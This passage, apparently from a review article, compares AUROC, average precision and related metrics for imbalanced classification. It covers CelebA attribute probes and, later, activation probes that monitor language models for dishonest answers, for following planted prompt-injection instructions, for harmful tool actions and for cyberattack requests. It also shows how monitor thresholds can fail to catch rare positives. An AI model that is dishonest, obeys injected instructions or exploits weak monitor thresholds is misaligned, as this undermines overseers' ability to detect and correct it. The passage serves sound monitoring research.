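| COMPAS: reoffending within two years | sex | 52.0% | 39.4% | 1.32 |
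| COMPAS | race | 55.4% | 42.3% | 1.31 |
| LSAC: passing the bar exam | race | 96.5% | 77.2% | 1.25 |
| MIMIC | sex | 12.5% | 11.9% | 1.05 |
| LSAC | sex | 96.0% | 95.0% | 1.01 |

For each dataset they trained many models with different settings. They asked whether models with a high overall AP tended to work better for the high-prevalence group, and whether this tendency was stronger for AP than for AUROC. The results were mixed when the groups had similar prevalences, but AP was more closely associated with an advantage for the high-prevalence group when the prevalences differed more. Across the eight comparisons, the size of this effect had a rank correlation of 0.905 with the prevalence ratio.

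This supports the theorem's general direction, but the eight comparisons come from only four datasets, and none has a prevalence below 9%. CelebA would be a harder test. Gray hair appears on about 8.6% of its faces labelled male and 1.0% of the others, according to the estimates used for the GAN hyperplanes. A researcher who chose between encoders by their overall AP on "Gray Hair" could easily pick one that had improved only on men.

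### How the claim about rare positives spread

McDermott and colleagues also investigated why so many researchers prefer AP for rare positives. They searched more than 1.5 million papers, narrowed the list with keywords and then language models, and checked the results by hand. Together with a manual search, this produced 424 papers claiming that AP is better than AUROC when positives are rare. Of these, 167 cited nothing in support, and another 135 cited only papers that don't make the claim.

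The most common wrong citation was to Davis and Goadrich. They argued that precision-recall curves can be more informative than ROC curves when classes are very unequal, but they did not argue that the area under the precision-recall curve is a better score than the area under the ROC curve. Readers can use a curve to find the threshold they care about, whereas the area averages over all thresholds. Poor citation doesn't make the claim about areas false, but it does make the number of papers repeating it weak evidence for it.

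Saito and Rehmsmeier's argument is narrower than many later versions of it. They limit it to testing a finished model, ideally on data with the real class proportions. McDermott and colleagues mostly discuss comparing models before anyone has decided how to use them, so both could be right about their own case.

### Does AUROC exaggerate?

Richardson and colleagues address another common complaint, that AUROC is too high when positives are rare. They simulated three classifiers on 10,000 examples, with 1, 9 or 99 negatives per positive. Each classifier's typical AUROC stayed the same at every ratio, while its AP changed greatly. They conclude that AUROC only seems inflated to people who treat AP as the true measure of quality.

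This is correct as long as the extra negatives resemble the old ones, but AUROC rises if they are easier. Suppose someone adds 900 pictures of empty rooms to the 100 images in ranking A, and the probe ranks them all below the lowest-ranked bald face. AUROC rises from 0.943 to 0.994, but AP stays at 0.560. Richardson and colleagues found the same pattern when they added easy negatives to a real dataset. They argue that AUROC should rise, because the task has become easier. However, this means a researcher can raise a probe's AUROC without improving its ranking of the difficult images.

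Their real dataset concerned which parts of an antibody bind to a target. A specialised model had an AUROC of 0.89 and an AP of 0.74, against 0.87 and 0.65 for a simple baseline. The gap in AUROC was small because the specialised model's advantage was concentrated near the top of the ranking. Class imbalance wasn't the cause, since balancing the classes left the gap unchanged.

Richardson and colleagues recommend a partial AUROC for people who care about the top of a ranking. It covers only false positive rates up to a chosen limit and, like the full AUROC, doesn't depend on prevalence. With their limit of 0.1, it separates the two classifiers that Saito and Rehmsmeier simulated. It also separates rankings A and B, whose average recall over that range is 59% and 43%.

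The limit on the false positive rate needs to be chosen carefully when positives are rare. For "Bald" in CelebA's test set, a limit of 0.1 allows about 1,950 false positives, while only about 420 faces are bald. Richardson and colleagues suggest the same limit for a scientist who can test only 100 of 100,000 antibodies, but it would allow almost 10,000 false positives. A limit near 0.001 would suit 100 tests much better.

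### Precision-recall-gain curves

Flach and Kull proposed a different compromise in *Precision-Recall-Gain Curves* (2015). They rescale precision and recall so that a classifier that flags everything has a precision gain of 0 and a perfect one has a gain of 1:

precision gain = (precision − π) / ((1 − π) × precision)

recall gain = (R − π) / ((1 − π) × R)

Substituting the earlier formula for precision reduces the first line to 1 − F/R, so precision gain doesn't depend on prevalence. Recall gain still depends on it, so the area under the new curve changes with prevalence even if the ROC curve stays the same.

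For rare attributes, recall gain also puts heavy weight on the top of the ranking. With a prevalence of 2.1%, half of the recall-gain axis covers recalls between 2.1% and 4.1%. In CelebA's test set, which has about 420 bald faces, that range runs from roughly the 9th bald face in the ranking to the 17th. The *meval* toolbox can calculate a partial area that excludes recall gains below a chosen minimum. It also reports a previously undescribed problem in the original method of calculating the full area.

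### The argument in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still disagree. *VAE-Inf* (2026) still prefers the area under the precision-recall curve for rare positives, citing Saito and Rehmsmeier, and *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) warns that AUROC can be misleading when classes are very unequal in size. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026) describes a competition to detect early cancer in the oesophagus. It takes up the argument of McDermott and colleagues and concludes that neither score is always preferable. It adds that neither shows how many false alarms doctors would have to deal with.

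*Wolff-Parkinson-White Detection at 471:1 Class Imbalance* (2026), a study of a rare heart condition, uses AP to choose between models and reports AUROC beside it. *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) rejects both scores. It sets a limit on the share of detections that may be false and looks for the highest recall within that limit. AUROC doesn't control this share, and the area under the precision-recall curve averages over thresholds where the share exceeds the limit.

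The choice of metric can change published rankings. *Evaluating link prediction* (2025) compared methods for predicting missing connections in networks. With ten negatives per positive, the methods ranked quite differently by AUROC than by area under the precision-recall curve on several networks.

Some researchers divide AP by prevalence to make scores comparable. *Routine laboratory trajectories encode the onset of organ-level complications in cancer* (2026) calls the result an enrichment ratio. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) uses the same ratio for probes that detect when a language model has called a tool incorrectly. Richardson and colleagues show that AP still depends on prevalence after dividing by it or subtracting it. The highest possible ratio is 1 divided by the prevalence, so a perfect probe would score 20 for a model that makes errors 5% of the time, but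 only 2 for one that makes them half the time. The ratio is useful for measuring improvement over chance, but poor for comparing probes across models with different error rates. The tool-calling study also reports AUROC, which suits that comparison better.

### Comparing two encoders on one attribute

When two encoders are tested on the same images, prevalence is the same for both, so the main objection of Richardson and colleagues to AP doesn't apply. They call the precision-recall curve "highly informative" for such comparisons. But AP still gives more weight than AUROC to the top of the ranking. A researcher who wants to know how accessible an attribute is in general has little reason to care mainly about the top, which is a reason to use AUROC as the main score. It makes sense to report AP as well. If the two scores rank the encoders differently, the ROC curves must cross, and plotting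 them will show where each encoder does better.

Label errors are another reason to report both average precision (AP) and AUROC. Suppose a probe ranks truly bald people perfectly, but one of the four "bald" labels is wrong and that image ranks 50th. With the other three at the top, AUROC is 0.880 and AP is 0.770. If all four labels are right but the top-ranked image shows a fifth bald person whom the annotators missed, AUROC is 0.990 and AP is 0.679. The wrong "yes" label low in the ranking lowers AUROC more than the wrong "no" label at the top does, while the reverse is true for AP. An encoder that leads on both scores is therefore less likely to lead because of one kind of labelling error.

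The same considerations apply to choosing a probe's settings. *Comprehensive language-image pre-training for 3D medical image understanding* (2025) selects the probe with the largest area under the precision-recall curve on validation data, because many of the abnormalities it looks for are rare. This choice is sensible if doctors will use the probe to find likely cases. If prevalence differs between groups of patients, the researcher should also check the chosen probe on each group.

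### Comparing attributes of different prevalence

Ordinary AP is a poor choice for comparing "Bald" with "Smiling", and the two sides mostly agree on this. AUROC is the simplest alternative. Normalised AP with a fixed reference prevalence also works, and gives more weight to the top of the ranking than AUROC does.

AUROC still depends on how easy each attribute's negatives are to tell from its positives. In CelebA, most faces without lipstick are labelled male, so a lipstick probe could get a high AUROC largely by recognising gender. Calculating AUROC separately for faces labelled male and not male would remove most of this advantage.

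### Finding rare examples

The argument for AP is stronger when the goal is to search a large collection, and McDermott and colleagues also recommend it for information retrieval. A probe with an AUROC of 0.95 may be nearly useless for search if thousands of negatives rank above most of the positives. The test set should have the same prevalence as the collection, or the researcher should reweight it to match.

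Someone who already knows how many images they can inspect can use precision and recall at that number instead of averaging over thresholds. If they have time for only ten, ranking B is the better choice, even though its AP is about half of A's.

If the search has to work for several groups, an overall AP can hide a failure in the group where the attribute is rarest. The researcher can calculate AP separately for each group, as Ramaswamy and colleagues did for their GAN hyperplanes, and compare encoders within each group.

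## Probes for rare properties in language models

Researchers also use probes to watch for rare behaviour in language models, such as dishonest answers. Positive examples can be scarce in training as well as in testing, because a well-behaved model may produce only a few confirmed ones among thousands of ordinary outputs. A language model computes a separate code for every token (a word or part of a word), so to get a single code for the whole text, researchers often average these codes or take the last one.

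### Training with one to ten positives

In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) tested how well probes learn from so few positives. They trained some probes on codes from Google's Gemma-2-9B to recognise spam emails, and others to recognise dishonest answers by Meta's larger Llama-3.3-70B. The honesty examples came from the MASK benchmark, which uses neutral questions to elicit a model's beliefs and then applies pressure to make it say something else.

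They kept only examples where the model knew the right answer, because a probe for dishonesty should not react to ignorance. For spam, this meant dropping every email that Gemma misjudged when asked. Those were probably the hardest emails, so the probes might score lower on unfiltered mail.

For each number of positives, they compared two training sets. The balanced set had as many negatives as positives, while the imbalanced set had 1,750 negatives for spam or 340 for honesty. The table gives the change in score from using the imbalanced set, averaged over the five types of probe with the highest AUROC. The last two rows show results for the spam probes on text messages, which were not in their training data.

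| Test | Positives in training | Change in AUROC | Change in recall at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam emails | 1 to 10 | +0.045 | +0.093 |
| Spam emails | 50 to 150 | 0.000 | +0.015 |
| Dishonest answers | 1 to 10 | +0.055 | +0.034 |
| Dishonest answers | 50 to 150 | +0.007 | +0.041 |
| Spam text messages | 1 to 10 | +0.012 | −0.031 |
| Spam text messages | 50 to 150 | −0.011 | −0.059 |

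With up to ten positives, the extra negatives clearly helped on the kind of data the probes had trained on. With 50 or more, AUROC barely improved, although recall on the honesty task still rose by about four points. On text messages, however, recall fell in both ranges. Training on more ordinary emails may help a probe recognize ordinary emails without helping it much with ordinary text messages.

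A related linear method, linear discriminant analysis, suggests why negatives can make up for missing positives. Its weight vector is

w = Σ⁻¹ (μ₊ − μ₋)

where μ₊ and μ₋ are the average codes of positives and negatives, and Σ describes how codes vary within a class. One spam email and one ordinary email differ in topic, length and tone, and a probe trained on that pair cannot tell which differences matter. With 1,750 ordinary emails, it can estimate μ₋ well and learn which directions vary a lot among emails that are not spam. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ reduces the weight on those directions. Only μ₊ still depends on the few positives. (When codes have more numbers than there are examples, as here, Σ needs some smoothing before anyone can invert it.)

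Tyagi and Heimersheim also used another language model to write extra spam emails in the style of the real ones. Doubling the positives this way raised AUROC by 0.026 and recall by 0.104 on average, about as much as doubling the number of real examples. Performance got worse at ten or twenty times the original number of positives, perhaps because the probes learned the style of the invented emails. Probes on larger Qwen3 models usually needed fewer positives, though not at every step up in size.

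These results are encouraging, but spam is an easy concept for a modern language model, as the researchers acknowledge. Someone with three confirmed cases of a new kind of dishonesty also can't know whether future cases will resemble them, and adding more negative examples doesn't solve that problem.

### Recall at a fixed false positive rate

Recall at a 1% false positive rate is the share of positives that score above the threshold at which the probe flags 1% of negatives. It is the height of the ROC curve at that rate. Tyagi and Heimersheim report it alongside AUROC because following up alarms takes effort, and a probe that ranks well on average may still find few positives before it raises too many false alarms.

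They tested on equal numbers of positives and negatives so that the imbalance in the training data would not skew the scores. Neither score depends on the proportions in the test set, so a fair comparison did not require this balance. Leaving out negatives to achieve it would also make the threshold less reliable. With 200 negatives, a 1% limit on false alarms allows only two, and one mislabelled example with a high score could move the threshold a long way.

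A balanced test also makes it easy to forget how a probe would perform in use. Suppose we run a probe with a recall of 0.9 at a 1% false positive rate on a million texts.

| Prevalence | Positives | Positives flagged | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 500,000 | 450,000 | 5,000 | 98.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 9,000 | 9,900 | 47.6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 900 | 9,990 | 8.3% |
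| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |

At a prevalence of 1 in 1,000, about eleven of every twelve alarms are false. That would be unacceptable if each alarm ended a user's conversation, but the probe could still be very useful if each alarm triggered a slower, more accurate check. It reduces the texts to check from a million to about 11,000 and keeps 90% of the positives. For half the alarms to be correct at the same recall, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.09%.

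It takes many negatives to establish that a false positive rate is so low. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, gives the minimum. Suppose a researcher sets the threshold at the highest score among m negatives that were not used in training. If the true false positive rate at some threshold is α, the chance that all m negatives fall below that threshold is (1 − α)^m. To be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than α, the researcher needs

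(1 − α)^m ≤ 0.05

This requires 59 negatives for a limit of 5%, 299 for 1%, and about 3,300 for 0.09%. The negatives must also be independent and resemble those the probe will be used on. Even then, the calculation does not measure recall, which might be zero at that threshold.

Gao describes a probe that used the codes of an AI agent that had just come across planted instructions to predict whether the agent would follow them. Its AUROC was 0.922, but at a threshold meant to limit false alarms to 5%, it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent followed them. If the cases are independent, the true recall is probably below about 8%. For two other monitors, thresholds meant to allow 10% false alarms produced 19% and 20% on the test cases.

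Part of the contrast arises because the two scores count different things. AUROC ranked single attempts, while the false-alarm limit applied to a case with ten attempts at the same task. If each harmless attempt has a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one in ten attempts is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40%

Errors on similar attempts usually occur together, which would lower the figure, but not below 5%. A threshold for whole cases therefore has to be stricter than one for single attempts. The same applies to a probe that checks every message in a long conversation. Researchers who report a false positive rate need to say whether it is per message, per conversation or per user.

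The results were better on two other tasks in the same study, where Gao combined the codes with information visible in the text. The monitor for high-stakes requests had an AUROC of 0.957 and caught 64% of positives at its 5% threshold. The monitor that predicted refusals had a lower AUROC, 0.935, but caught 72%. The comparison shows that AUROC only loosely predicts recall at a strict threshold, though it doesn't show which monitor is better, because the tasks differ.

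### Class weights in training

Imbalance in training raises a different question from imbalance in testing. In testing, the question is which score to report. In training, it is whether the few positives have enough influence on the fit. A common remedy is to multiply the loss on each positive by a weight c:

L = −(1/N) Σ [ c y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p) ]

Weighting each positive by c in the loss has the same effect as repeating it c times in the training set, apart from the overall scale of the loss. The "balanced" setting in common software gives both classes the same total weight, so with 10 positives and 1,750 negatives, c is 175.

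To see what the weight does, suppose a share q of the examples with a particular code are positive. Their average loss is lowest when

p / (1 − p) = c × q / (1 − q)

Multiplying the odds by c adds log c to the log-odds, so the probe's score w·z + b should rise by log c for every code. If a linear score can match the true log-odds and there is plenty of data, weighting adds log c to b and leaves w unchanged. With c = 175, every score rises by about 5.2. The probe then gives far more "yes" answers at its usual threshold of zero, so accuracy, recall and F1 can change greatly. But the ranking stays the same, and so do AUROC, AP and recall at a fixed false positive rate.

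Real probes don't meet these conditions exactly, so weighting can also change w, for better or worse. Bakker and Louizos (2026) tested this in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, using probes that predicted whether a safety classifier would label a model's response as unsafe. About 2% to 12% of responses were unsafe, depending on the model and the source of the prompts. The probes took as input the angles between each code and 600 reference codes, rather than the raw codes, so that a probe trained on one model could also work on another.

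Balancing the classes did not generally help. On the model that had supplied the training data, it raised AUROC by 0.4 points with one set of prompts and lowered it by 0.2 with the other. On other models, it lowered AUROC by 2.1 and 0.9 points. Recall at a 10% false positive rate also fell in three of the four comparisons. These changes are modest, as the calculation above would suggest.

Weighting did help with a more complicated probe that learns which tokens to focus on. Bakker and Louizos suggest that rare positives otherwise provide too little training signal for it to learn where the relevant tokens are. Even with weights, this probe performed worse overall than the linear one on the same features.

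The results of Tyagi and Heimersheim are consistent with this. Their linear probes used balanced weights, so the extra negatives gave the probes more information without increasing the negatives' share of the loss. They found weighting worked better than resampling, but don't report a comparison with unweighted training. Their main result is a reason not to balance the classes by discarding negatives.

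A change in threshold can look like a change in ability. *Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) fine-tuned a whole language model to decide when an assistant should speak up in a group conversation, which was appropriate about 13% of the time. When the share of "speak" examples in training was raised from 13% to 50%, the average F1 across the two classes fell from 0.455 to 0.357. AUROC was 0.637 for the original model and 0.66 (95% interval 0.58 to 0.74) after training on the 50% mixture. A small change in ranking is still possible, but a shift towards speaking too often explains most of the drop in F1.

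*Taking the PULSE of Medical Reasoning* (2026) trained a probe to detect errors in a model's medical reasoning, and gave the errors a weight of 3 because they made up 26% of the training examples. Weights from 2 to 5 gave similar results. The stated purpose was to stop the probe from always predicting the majority class, but lowering the threshold after training could often do the same.

### Two positives among 2,560 responses

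In *PRISM* (2026), Bonás, Almeida and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a language model was about to propose a harmful action with a tool, such as filtering job candidates by where they live. They used the probes to choose a layer of the model for later experiments. For one model, Qwen3.5-9B, only 2 of the 2,560 validation responses were harmful. Always answering "harmless" would have been 99.92% accurate, while the chosen probe was 93.83% accurate.

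The probe is much less accurate than a classifier that ignores the codes and always gives the same answer. Bonás and colleagues instead used balanced accuracy, on which the probe scored 96.91% and the constant classifier would score 50%. These figures imply that the probe caught both harmful responses and wrongly flagged about 6% of the others. If every response had counted equally, that would be roughly 158 false alarms for two correct detections, a precision of just over 1%.

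But balanced accuracy can't make up for having only two positives. If the probe had missed one of them, the score would have dropped to about 72%. Even if the two had been independent, catching both would be compatible with a true recall as low as 16%. In fact, both came from the same family of related scenarios, one of eleven. When Bonás and colleagues resampled the families to estimate the uncertainty, 35% of the resamples contained no harmful response, so balanced accuracy was undefined for them. They warn that narrow intervals from the remaining resamples are weak evidence of whether they chose the right layer.

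Bakker and Louizos had the same problem with AUROC. One model gave unsafe answers to only 1% of the prompts in one set, and one of its three test samples contained none, so there were no positives to rank. With 200 responses in a test sample, this would happen by chance about 13% of the time. The researcher needs more positives, or a test set guaranteed to contain some, because no choice of score can fix the problem.

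### Which scores recent studies report

The largest of these studies, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, used AUROC alone. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 yes-or-no tasks to test probes on the output of sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that converts a model's internal activations into a much longer list of features, most of them zero for any given text. The researchers hoped these features would help when data were scarce, mislabelled or imbalanced.

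To test the effect of class imbalance, they varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95% in 19 steps, in both the training and test sets. At each step they used validation data to pick the best of several ordinary probing methods, then added sparse-autoencoder probes to the candidates and picked again. Adding these probes did not meaningfully improve results on average at any share.

The study used AUROC because it doesn't require a threshold. AUROC also suited this design because prevalence doesn't affect it, so any trend across the 19 steps must come from training, apart from random error. However, a 5% share is a mild imbalance compared with 10 positives among 1,750 negatives, so the study provides little evidence about the rarest properties.

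The next table compares the main choices.

| Study | Positives in testing | Scores for probes | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kantamneni and colleagues | 5% to 95% | AUROC | needs no threshold |
| Tyagi and Heimersheim | 50% | AUROC, recall at a 1% false positive rate | false alarms are costly |
| Bakker and Louizos | mostly 2% to 12% | AUROC, recall at a 10% false positive rate | first is insensitive to imbalance, second is closer to use |
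| Mendi and Bent | about 13% | AUROC, with balanced accuracy second | accuracy misleads when one class is rare |
| *Taking the PULSE of Medical Reasoning* | 22% and 36% | AUROC, area under the precision-recall curve | prevalence differs between test sets |
| Bonás and colleagues | 0.08% for one model | balanced accuracy | less sensitive to imbalance than accuracy |

Only one of the six reports a precision-recall area. The others that measure performance near the top of the ranking use recall at a fixed false positive rate. Unlike AP, this score does not change with prevalence, but it describes only a single point. A probe can do well at a false positive rate of 10% and badly at 1%. For a property that occurs once in 1,000 texts, a 10% limit would allow about 100 false positives for every positive in the data.

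### Setting a threshold for Gemini

Google DeepMind took a different approach for probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, needed a single threshold, because a probe in use has to decide whether to act. They chose the threshold that minimised a weighted average of error rates on several validation datasets:

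weighted error = Σ wᵢ × errorᵢ / Σ wᵢ

The weight was 50 for false alarms on ordinary requests, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false alarms on legitimate security questions that resemble attacks. The weights were chosen to keep false alarms on ordinary requests close to zero, because attacks are very rare, while allowing occasional mistakes on the security questions.

These weights combine how rare attacks are with how much each kind of mistake matters. If 1 request in 1,000 were an attack, there would be 999 harmless requests that could raise a false alarm for every attack that could be missed. Weighting the false alarm rate ten times as heavily as the miss rate would then treat one missed attack as about as bad as 100 false alarms. Stating separately how common attacks are assumed to be and how bad each mistake is would make such a choice easier to judge.

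An earlier version of the study gave missed attacks a weight of 1 instead of 5. The table shows the effect of this difference on a linear probe that averages over all tokens. The last column is calculated assuming that 1 request in 1,000 is an attack and the rest are ordinary.

| Weight on missed attacks | False alarms, ordinary requests | False alarms, security questions | Attacks missed | Precision at 1 in 1,000 |
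|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.05% | 11.4% | 13.7% | 8% |
| 1 | 0.06% | 2.7% | 29.9% | 54% |

With the lower weight, the probe misses about twice as many attacks, but most of its alarms would be correct. Kramár and colleagues preferred the higher weight because the miss rates had become extremely high on some datasets. They also tried fixed limits on the false positive rate, but found them confusing because the score jumps whenever a probe crosses the limit.

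In the first row, the false alarm rate at the same threshold is eleven times as high for security questions as for ordinary requests. A "1% false positive rate" therefore means little without a description of the negatives. Recall also varies widely. The table's figures for missed attacks come from short prompts, but across all five attack test sets, the same linear probe missed between 14% and 99% of attacks. A single pooled recall would mostly depend on how many examples of each kind the test set contained.

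More complex probes did better. The one that Kramár and colleagues selected had a weighted test error of 2.6%, compared with 6.2% for the linear probe. The best results came from using a probe to classify the clear cases and a language model to classify the uncertain ones, which were fewer than a tenth of the total. This combination had a lower error than the language model alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost, although the uncertainty intervals were wide.
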